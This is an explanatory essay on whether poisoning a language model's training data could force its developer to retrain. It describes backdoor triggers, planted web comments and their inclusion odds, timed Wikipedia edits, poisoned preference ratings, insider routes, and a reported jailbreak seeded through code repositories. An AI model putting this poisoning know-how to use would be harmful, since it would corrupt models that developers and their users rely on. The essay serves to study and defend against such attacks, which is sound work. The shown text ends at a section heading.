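# Poisoning a language model to force its developer to retrain it

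## What it means to force a retraining

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to add text to that collection to make the finished model misbehave. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and they mostly study what an attacker could make a poisoned model do. An attacker could also simply want to spoil the model so badly that its developer has to discard it and pay to train it again.

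A developer might release a model in the spring and hear from an outside researcher that summer. The researcher sends the developer a list of several hundred web pages from the model's training data, all by one author, that tie an odd phrase to some unwanted behaviour. By then the model has customers and the developer has paid for the training. The developer can ignore the pages, block the phrase, give the model some corrective training, go back to last year's model, or retrain from scratch.

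The case is invented, but a harmless version exists. The makers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, put two such phrases, each three Latin words long, into their own training data, one to switch the model's output from English to French and the other to German. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that they wanted a test model with poison they knew about.

### How a model is made, and where poison can enter

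Building a language model starts with collecting text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that the company's own crawler fetched between March 2024 and July 2026. It also lists datasets from other firms, conversations from users who allow it, physical texts, and text that other AI models wrote. The total is more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Outsiders can add text to several of these sources, most easily the public web.

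Programs then filter the crawl, removing duplicates, pages in the wrong language and poor-quality text, so much of it never reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify three conditions that a planted text must meet. An outsider must be able to write on the page, the crawler must capture the text, and the filters must let it through. Multiplying the chances of these three gives the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the final training data.

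The developer then pretrains the model, which is the long and expensive first stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which the run can resume. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by giving it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then training it on judgements of which answers are better. Poison can also enter at this stage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that developers may gather these examples and ratings from large numbers of people.

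The stages differ greatly in length. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described in unusual detail how they made one family of models, and they also released the data and intermediate checkpoints. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished assistant. The main pretraining run took roughly 44 days, two short stages on specially chosen material took another two and a half, and post-training took nine.

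A developer with poisoned data can use that timetable to estimate roughly how much training it would have to repeat. If the poison is in the post-training examples, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before post-training and repeat nine days of work. If it is in the specially chosen material, the developer has to repeat eleven or twelve days, about a fifth of the whole. Poison in the main web collection is much worse, because developers mix that collection before training, which scatters the bad documents through it. Suppose there are 250 of them, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). If they are placed at random, the first one appears, on average, after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4 per cent. Returning to a checkpoint from before that point saves almost no work. A later checkpoint might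 still be good enough, since the damage takes time to build up, but the developer would have to test it to find out.

An attacker who plants text on the web today can affect the pretraining of future models, but not of models already on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so a comment posted in August came too late for that model. The gap between data collection and release can be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July 2026 and was still collecting some of its data that month, probably for the later stages of training.

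A deployed model can be poisoned only through later updates, such as further training on conversations with users. Text planted on a web page can also affect the model if it reads the page while answering a question, but NIST treats that as a separate attack, indirect prompt injection. This attack does not change the model's parameters, and blocking the page ends it, so it gives the developer no reason to retrain.

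The delay puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because they have to choose the text months ahead without knowing what data the developer will collect or how it will filter that data. The developer can inspect the data afterwards, with whatever tools exist by then. Anthropic, which ran the 250-document experiments with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

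### What poison does to a model

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others also use it for "model poisoning", in which an attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished, corrupted model. An attacker who wants to force a developer to retrain is an outsider without that control, so only data poisoning is relevant here. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

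An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. Such attacks predate language models. NIST describes an early one against spam filters, in which the attacker sent spam full of words common in ordinary mail. The filter learned from this spam, began to block legitimate messages, and became too unreliable to use.

A backdoor is narrower because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other feature. The model performs normally on all other inputs. Gaperon, for example, should behave normally until someone types the Latin words.

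The 250-document experiments tested a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger but let them write normally without it. Anthropic calls this a "denial-of-service" attack, although that name suggests an availability attack. The experiments did not show that 250 web pages can ruin a model.

Some poison fits neither definition. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured which company the models preferred. The poison had no trigger and did not make the models generally worse. A developer could find it hard to judge how serious this damage is, because the model still works and the harm comes from what it leads people to believe.

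### Older ways to make a target overspend

Making an opponent spend money is an old idea in computer security. Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, described what the security architect Christofer Hoff called "economic denial of sustainability". Cloud customers pay for what they use, so an attacker who floods a cloud-hosted service with plausible requests can run up its owner's bill without knocking the service offline. Others in the discussion doubted that this was new. One recalled hackers who took revenge on companies with bad support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines, and another compared it to click fraud in online advertising. Hoff replied that its age didn't matter, because most firms moving to the cloud had no means of detecting it. More recently, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*,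 studied the attack in systems that add computing capacity automatically as traffic grows.

Attackers can make a language model more expensive to run because each answer uses computing power. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing by sending requests in bulk. A subtler method uses inputs designed to require unusually large amounts of computation, which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls sponge examples. The usual defenses include per-user quotas, rate limits, and a cutoff for queries that run too long.

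Forced retraining, like denial of wallet, is a cost-imposition attack, which aims to make the target spend money, computing power or time. Denial of wallet runs up a bill only while the requests keep coming, and the operator can stop it within minutes of noticing. Poisoning targets an investment the developer has already made, which rate limits can't recover. OWASP (2026) lists data and model poisoning separately from unbounded consumption, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

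The developer is also better placed than the victim of the cloud attack, who is charged whether or not they agree. A developer whose model has been poisoned pays for a second training run only if it decides to retrain. Whether an attacker can force a retraining therefore depends on what a sensible developer would choose.

### When retraining is the cheapest answer

Each possible response i costs c_i to carry out and leaves behind an expected harm h_i, and the developer picks the response with the lowest c_i + h_i. Poisoning forces retraining only when training again from scratch has the lowest total. This means that, for every alternative, the extra money that retraining costs must be less than the extra expected harm that the alternative would leave.

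Cost includes computing power, delay and lost sales. The cost of retraining excludes any training the developer would have done anyway. Harm includes customers' losses, legal liability and damaged trust, each weighted by its probability. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders will retrain less often than the public would like. Retraining does not reduce the harm to zero, because the new data may contain undetected poison.

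Here is the rule applied to two invented cases, in millions of dollars. In the first, the developer knows the trigger, which makes the model write nonsense. In the second, the planted pages taught the model to write insecure code after certain phrases. Banks use the model for programming, and the developer cannot tell whether its list of those phrases is complete.

| Response | Cost | Harm left, nonsense case | Total | Harm left, insecure-code case | Total |
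|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Block the known phrases | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 180 | 180.5 |
| Corrective fine-tuning, with tests | 2 | 1 | **3** | 90 | 92 |
| Go back to last year's model | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Retrain from scratch | 60 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 5 | **65** |

In the nonsense case, corrective fine-tuning is much cheaper, and retraining would waste more than 57 million dollars. The attacker has still cost the developer 3 million, which may be a good return on a few hundred web pages but is a twentieth of what a forced retraining would have cost. In the insecure-code case, retraining has the lower total, though by less than the first column of harms might suggest. If better tests reduced the harm left after fine-tuning from 90 to 60, the total for fine-tuning would fall to 62, and the developer would keep the model because it knew more about the poison,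 even though the poison itself was the same.

The table also leaves out the option of waiting for the next model, which most developers have. This option makes retraining harder to force when releases are frequent. If a successor is due in four months, the developer can patch the current model, remove the planted pages from the successor's data, and accept the remaining harm for four months instead of the model's whole working life, which is the period used in the table.

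### What the attack needs

An attacker can force a retraining only if four conditions are met. The poison has to get into the training data. It has to do damage that the developer cares about. The developer has to discover the damage after paying for the training, because it can simply delete any planted pages it finds beforehand. Finally, no cheaper repair can be good enough under the rule above.

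The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Damage large enough to make a model useless is usually easy to see, and NIST notes that ordinary performance measures tend to catch availability attacks. A developer that tests its checkpoints during pretraining would probably notice the damage and stop with much of the budget unspent. A backdoor can pass every routine test and never be noticed. The attacker may then have a working backdoor, but the developer has no reason to retrain. An attacker who only wants to impose the cost of retraining could announce the poisoning after release. With a detailed announcement, however, the developer would know what to repair, and a vague one is easier to disbelieve.

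The fourth condition is the least settled. Graf and colleagues write that dealing with poisoned pretraining data "may require retraining models from scratch", but they offer this as a reason to study the problem and did not compare ways of repairing a poisoned model. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because ordinary post-training on clean data, with no attempt to remove the poison, undid most of its effect in their larger models. However, the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

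Each condition matters only if the ones before it hold, so the chance of forcing a retraining is the product of the chances at each step. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of the four steps would succeed about once in sixteen attempts.

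## How poisoned text reaches the training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get anything into the data, and describes two cheap ways to do it.

One attack works on large collections of captioned pictures, which researchers use to train image models. Each collection is a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains, served nothing harmful from them, and over six months counted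 more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The attack matters less for language models because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't alter existing copies.

The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before it was copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling but publishes a complete copy twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is on the page when it is copied stays in that copy for good, and the time of copying was predictable. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles. The edits are free, but at that success rate an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,800 bad edits in the day or so that the copying takes, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would make that difficult.

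Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired domains, and found none. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a later case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly learned from the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety training. The evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and a model whose safety training can be bypassed is still far from ruined.

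Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues studied the comment sections of ordinary websites to see whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web.

### The odds for a planted comment

Their method, which they call HalfLife, puts a number on each of the three conditions that a planted text must meet.

The page has to accept text from outsiders. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, so they set the chance that a page accepts such text at 0.034.

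The comment must then survive text extraction, in which a program removes menus, buttons and other clutter, keeping what looks like the main text. The researchers took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program that Dolma 3's makers used. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

Finally, the page has to pass the filters. Simple rules on length, repetition, odd symbols and blocked sites let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a program that scores the quality of the writing. Multiplying the three gives about 0.055. The inclusion probability is therefore

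0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get n documents into the training data, an attacker has to try about n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. A simple backdoor was achieved with 250 documents, so with p = 0.0013, an attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages.

That figure overstates the work involved in the attack, because most of the 192,000 pages have no comments and the attacker would only have to look at them. The attacker would post about 6,500 comments, or 3.4% of the total. On the other hand, Graf and colleagues make the threat look larger when they point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, since an attacker would reach that share only by trying every page in the crawl.

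The filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of its page, so whether it gets through depends mainly on the text around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. An attacker therefore gains little from better wording, but a developer can't rely on these filters to catch a planted comment on an otherwise acceptable page.

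### How far to trust the estimate

Graf and colleagues simulated all of this because posting poison on real websites could have harmed people. They posted comments only on their own private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, set to accept anonymous comments. On a real site, a spam filter or moderator may block the comment. The crawler also has to visit the page after the attacker posts the comment and before anyone deletes it. HalfLife does not include the probability that the comment gets through or that the crawler visits in time.

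It also counts a page as open to attack if it shows comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker can open accounts, but that takes time and gives the site another chance to stop them.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter for an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data. The removal rate in the last row is invented.

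| Assumption | Inclusion probability | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfLife's estimate | 0.13% | 192,000 | 6,500 |
| Only pages that need no account | 0.03% | 850,000 | 6,500 |
| The same, and sites remove nine in ten comments before the crawl | 0.003% | 8.5 million | 65,000 |

An attacker's odds could be better than the estimate, which is an average over pages, because an attacker need not choose pages at random. Developers who publish their data and filters, as the makers of Olmo 3 do, also show attackers which sites pass the filters. Graf and colleagues add that models for less common languages may be easier to poison, because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

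The estimate also relies on a single set of filters, Dolma 3's, and uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for laboratories' own crawlers. Anthropic, for example, reports that its crawler does not access pages behind passwords or CAPTCHAs, and lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites among the main things it crawls. This mix differs from the web as a whole, and nobody outside the company knows how its filters treat comments. For such a laboratory, 0.13% is a reasonable first guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

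### Advertisements and rewritten text

An advertiser can pay to put words on thousands of other people's pages, but the inclusion probability is close to zero for advertisements that scripts load. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose contents never became part of the page's text. About 6% of the slots contained text, none of it from an advertiser.

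Planted text that gets past the filters can still lose its effect, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison, using GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiments survived in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers attached to a trigger fell in between. The answer usually survived, but the trigger, which the backdoor needs in order to work, survived in only 6.7% of documents.

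If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would have to try about 16 million pages to get 250 gibberish documents through, but only about 294,000 to get the same number of documents with slanted claims through. Rewriting is therefore a good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against propaganda, which reads like other opinions on the web. The protection disappears if the developer also keeps the original pages in the training data.

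### Contractors, users and insiders

Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning through the web as "spray and pray" because the attacker controls little of what happens after posting. Other routes offer more control but require access that most people lack.

Developers buy or commission much of their post-training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude 4, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources. A dishonest contractor could write bad examples or mark the worse of two answers as better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this mislabelling arguably the most realistic attack on preference data, and notes that existing defences gave limited protection in earlier experiments. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes an experiment in which poisoned preference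 data planted a backdoor that let users bypass a model's safety measures.

These experiments assume the attacker is already in the workforce. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned image generators, describes such access as "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". There is some evidence that suppliers can be careless. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet of instructions for people working on Claude's training data, which was in a publicly accessible online folder. The data-labelling firm Surge AI apparently made the spreadsheet. The article does not describe any tampering with data.

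Users can get poisoned text into the training data without special access, because when they rate a chatbot's answers, the developer may train on the ratings and the conversations. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on users' chats unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in.

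In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one ordinary user could do with only prompts and ratings. Their simulated attacker prompted a model to give a mix of true and false answers, then rated the false ones as good. The researchers trained an open seven-billion-parameter model on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. On two-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the attacker phrased the prompts. Guessing would produce about 50%.

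Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the poison's effect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still picked false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% without poison. Making the model state false facts in its own words was much harder, and it did so in only 16% of its answers even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 poisoned examples. With another common training method, the effect on two-choice questions shrank to 11%.

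This route has the best evidence of those that bypass the web, because the attacker in the experiment could do only what a real user can do. However, Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial developers' safeguards, and a company with millions of ratings may use only a small selection of them.

Insiders have better access than other attackers, but the fewest publicly documented cases of poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that employees already have the logins and knowledge that an outsider would need to steal, but the cases it describes mostly involve theft rather than poisoning, such as engineers accused of taking Tesla's Autopilot code to a competitor. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, based on judgement rather than measured frequency. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*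 (2026), leading developers admit that they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

An attacker would have trouble forcing a full retraining through contractors or users, because their data usually goes into post-training, which the developer can redo without repeating the pretraining. An insider might also reach the pretraining data, but one who only wants to waste a training run has simpler options, such as introducing bugs into the training software, which Banerjee and Aarne consider quite plausible.

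### Keeping planted text out, and what it costs

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove all comments from crawled pages or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Removing comments would close the route that HalfLife measures, but it would also lose genuine discussion, which on some technical sites contains the useful answer. The researchers did not measure that loss, but their figures give a rough idea of its size. Even discarding every page with comments would remove about 3.4% of the crawled pages, and discarding only those that accept comments without an account would remove less than 1%.

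Better filters for the whole collection are harder to build. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much, which is still only 287 million tokens in a training set of 100 trillion. They present this as bad news for the developer, but an attacker who relies on comments would have to post 6.5 million of them instead of 6,500, and website owners would be much more likely to notice. The greater difficulty is that such a filter also removes clean text. If it wrongly rejected just 1% of a developer's ten trillion tokens, the developer would lose 100 billion. Banerjee and Aarne note that many filters do well in controlled tests but reject too much good text to be practical at full scale.

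Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new comments with suspicion. They would have to keep old crawls and match them page by page, and the check would raise many false alarms because active discussions keep gaining new comments. Carlini and colleagues compared pictures from a 2018 collection with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online, 1.8 million had changed, counting even resizing as a change. A strict rule that rejected every altered picture would have thrown out 62% of those still online.

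A short delay before releasing text helps more where someone is checking it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each copy for a day instead of five minutes before releasing it, editors would catch 90% of the vandalism instead of 50%. The rest of the web has no such editors. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, suggests trusting only material that appears on many different sites. This rule would make an attacker work harder, but it would also discard anything that only one site has published. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now.

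Website owners can stop some planted comments before a crawler collects them by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive messages. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so a change to its standard settings could protect a large part of the web. Owners would have to moderate comments and readers would have to put up with registering, while AI developers would benefit without doing any of the work. Owners have their own reasons to fight spam, but a developer can't control how well they do it.

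Good records help with every route, although they don't keep poison out. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the address and collection date of each web page, the name of the model that wrote each piece of synthetic text, and a log of every later change to the data. The NSA also recommends digital signatures, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed, and suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison. A supplier can honestly sign such a certificate without knowing that a dishonest worker has poisoned the data. A developer who receives a list of several hundred suspicious pages could use these records to check quickly whether the pages were in the training data and at which stage.

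The records take up storage, and the security measures around them slow people down, which Banerjee and Aarne give as one reason companies don't adopt them. Their measures against insiders also slow people down. They suggest requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams so that no employee knows how to get past all of them. They concede that dividing the work this way may also make the filters worse.

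## How much poison does how much damage

Making a model worse at everything takes more than a million times as much poison as planting a simple backdoor in it. The 250-document result for backdoors is therefore no guide to how much poison would ruin a model. The difference matters because a developer can't sell a ruined model but can keep selling one with a backdoor.

### Random text and general damage

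The crudest way to ruin a model is to fill its training data with junk. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by training models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 8 billion tokens of web data, with random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They then measured each model's prediction loss on clean text. This loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token.

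With 5% noise the loss rose by 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. No model collapsed, and all of them kept improving with longer training. Part of the rise occurred because the models trained with noise had seen less real text after the same number of steps. The gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of real text. On Wikipedia articles and research papers, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the clean one.

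Ru and colleagues explain this with a proof that assumes real text never looks like the start of a passage of random text. Under that assumption, a model can learn what follows random text without changing its predictions about real text. It also has little to learn, since random tokens have almost no pattern, and the models' loss on the random text fell very slowly.

Prediction loss can miss some harm. On four text-classification tasks, simple classifiers averaged 71.2% accuracy when built on the clean model and 71.3% when built on the model with 20% noise. When Ru and colleagues used 5% noise clustered in one part of the vocabulary, the loss rose less than with evenly spread noise, but the classifiers' accuracy fell to 69.8%. A drop of 1.4 points would annoy a developer, but they could still sell the model.

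Later work with more noise and larger models also found a gradual decline. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the training sequences with random tokens in models of 160 million parameters, and smaller shares in models of one billion. They also found that a brief first stage of training, on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences generated by small random networks, protected models against the noise. With 15% noise, the billion-parameter model then needed 49% less natural text to match the final loss of a model without this stage. The stage also helped on clean data, so a developer might adopt it for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

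Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how general damage grows with the dose. Their poison was the kind that plants backdoors, a trigger followed by gibberish or French, but they used more of it than backdoor researchers usually do and tested the models on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage approximately followed a power law:

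Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poison's share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the poison halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

Halder and colleagues measured values of a that were not whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts 2. The argument is that training moves a model towards the lowest point of its loss, where the curve is flat, so a small push away from that point does little harm and a push twice as large does four times as much harm. They proved that this holds whenever the loss is smooth and training has reached the lowest point. They suggest that it doesn't apply to their experiments because a model learns some things very slowly, and training stops before the model has finished learning them. In their theory, a starts near 1 in large models and rises as training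 goes on. In the experiments, a was also higher in larger models, so the damage to those models shrank faster as the dose fell.

### When training breaks down

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue that Ru and colleagues tested too narrow a kind of noise. Ru and colleagues drew their random tokens from the model's whole vocabulary, but junk on the web often uses only a few symbols, like the strings of digits and letters that programs use as identifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried noise vocabularies from five to 200,000 tokens, in models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds, because two runs with the same data and settings can turn out differently.

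Some of the runs on poisoned data diverged, but none of the runs on clean data did. In normal training, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, with occasional brief spikes. In a run that diverges, the loss climbs and stays high. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 consecutive steps. On the scale they used, a rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability.

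In a 540-million-parameter model with 55% noise, training runs diverged more often as the noise vocabulary shrank, though the choice of tokens in a five-token vocabulary made almost no difference. Larger models diverged more often than smaller ones, and adding layers increased the risk much more than making each layer wider. In the most extreme case, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three out of 20 runs with only 5% noise. Models built from many "expert" subnetworks, of which only a few process each token, diverged about as often as ordinary ones.

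These results depended on the training settings. The models did not use QK-layernorm, a common technique that rescales some internal values to limit the size of attention scores, which determine how strongly the model links each token to the others. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, every run stayed stable, even with 70% noise, which had made every run diverge without it. They did not report the same test on the 35-layer model. Their runs were also short, at 20,000 steps or about 5 billion tokens, so the experiments could have missed later divergence.

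Divergence is a poor way to force a developer to discard a finished model, because it happens during training. The training program records the loss at every step, so the engineers would see it climb, and no developer would go on to release the model. The engineers could return to a checkpoint from before the loss climbed, then clean the data or add QK-layernorm. The attacker would have wasted the computing time since that checkpoint and some of the engineers' time.

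The highest attention score could also give the engineers an early warning. In the settings where noise made some runs diverge, it had passed about 1,800 by step 1,000. In the settings where overly large updates made training diverge, it had passed about 4,000. A developer whose run diverges with a score between about 1,800 and 4,000 therefore has good reason to suspect the data.

An outsider would struggle to recreate these conditions. Zhang and colleagues inserted noise throughout the documents in the training set, while an attacker on the web can add text to only some pages. A filter for repetition or odd symbols also removes long runs of the same five tokens.

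### Poison designed to do the most harm

Carefully chosen poison can do far more damage than random noise, at least under ideal conditions. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) attacked neural networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. With as little as 1% of the training points poisoned, the networks did no better than guessing.

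At each step, the training program calculates a gradient from a batch of examples and uses it to adjust the network's parameters. The attacker works out an adjustment that would make the network worse, then searches for pictures that will produce a similar adjustment when the program trains on them. They add these pictures to the batch, wait for the network to change, and make new ones for the next step.

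The attacker therefore has to know the network's parameters throughout training and be able to add new data at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this a worst case, and chose it to compare poisoned data fairly with attacks that tamper with the gradients directly. They also report that earlier attackers who had to prepare all their poison in advance only slightly reduced a network's performance. In one earlier study, researchers claimed to have made a network unusable, but they had to poison at least 80% of the data, and the damage was still less severe.

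Someone planting text on the web is in the same weak position as those earlier attackers, because they can't see the parameters or adapt the text as training goes on. Bouaziz and colleagues also did not test language models. The search would probably be harder there, because an attacker can change a picture by tiny amounts but has to build text from whole tokens. The 1% figure therefore doesn't justify expecting that poisoning 1% of a web collection would ruin a language model.

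The method is more relevant to projects that spread training across many participants, who may receive the current parameters and send back data or updates. Bouaziz and colleagues also describe attacks meant only to slow training down, which they point out could be expensive for the owner of a large model. That would be a cost-imposition attack, but it needs the same access.

### What 250 documents did

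A backdoor needs much less poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

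Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. To see whether a model had learned the backdoor, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Gibberish is hard to predict, so it has high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that level the text had visibly degraded.

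With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, but the attack was about equally effective in both. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

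Clean text probably does so little to protect against a backdoor because none of it contains the trigger. Ordinary documents help correct a model that planted documents have made worse at ordinary English, but when the planted documents teach it to produce gibberish after a particular odd phrase, no other document shows that phrase followed by anything else. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean data.

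A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved checkpoint. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. They gave one poisoned Pythia model eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its scores differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point and were slightly higher on some tests.

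The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

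success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, the backdoor works half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and with about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

They repeated the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the company's public fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switched the answers to German worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended on how strongly the service adjusted the model at each step. With the strongest setting they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, and with the weakest the attack needed 90. The "near-constant number" in the paper's title therefore holds only for changes in dataset size. The number can vary several-fold with the training settings,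 and it may vary much more with the behaviour the attacker wants.

### Harder backdoors need more poison

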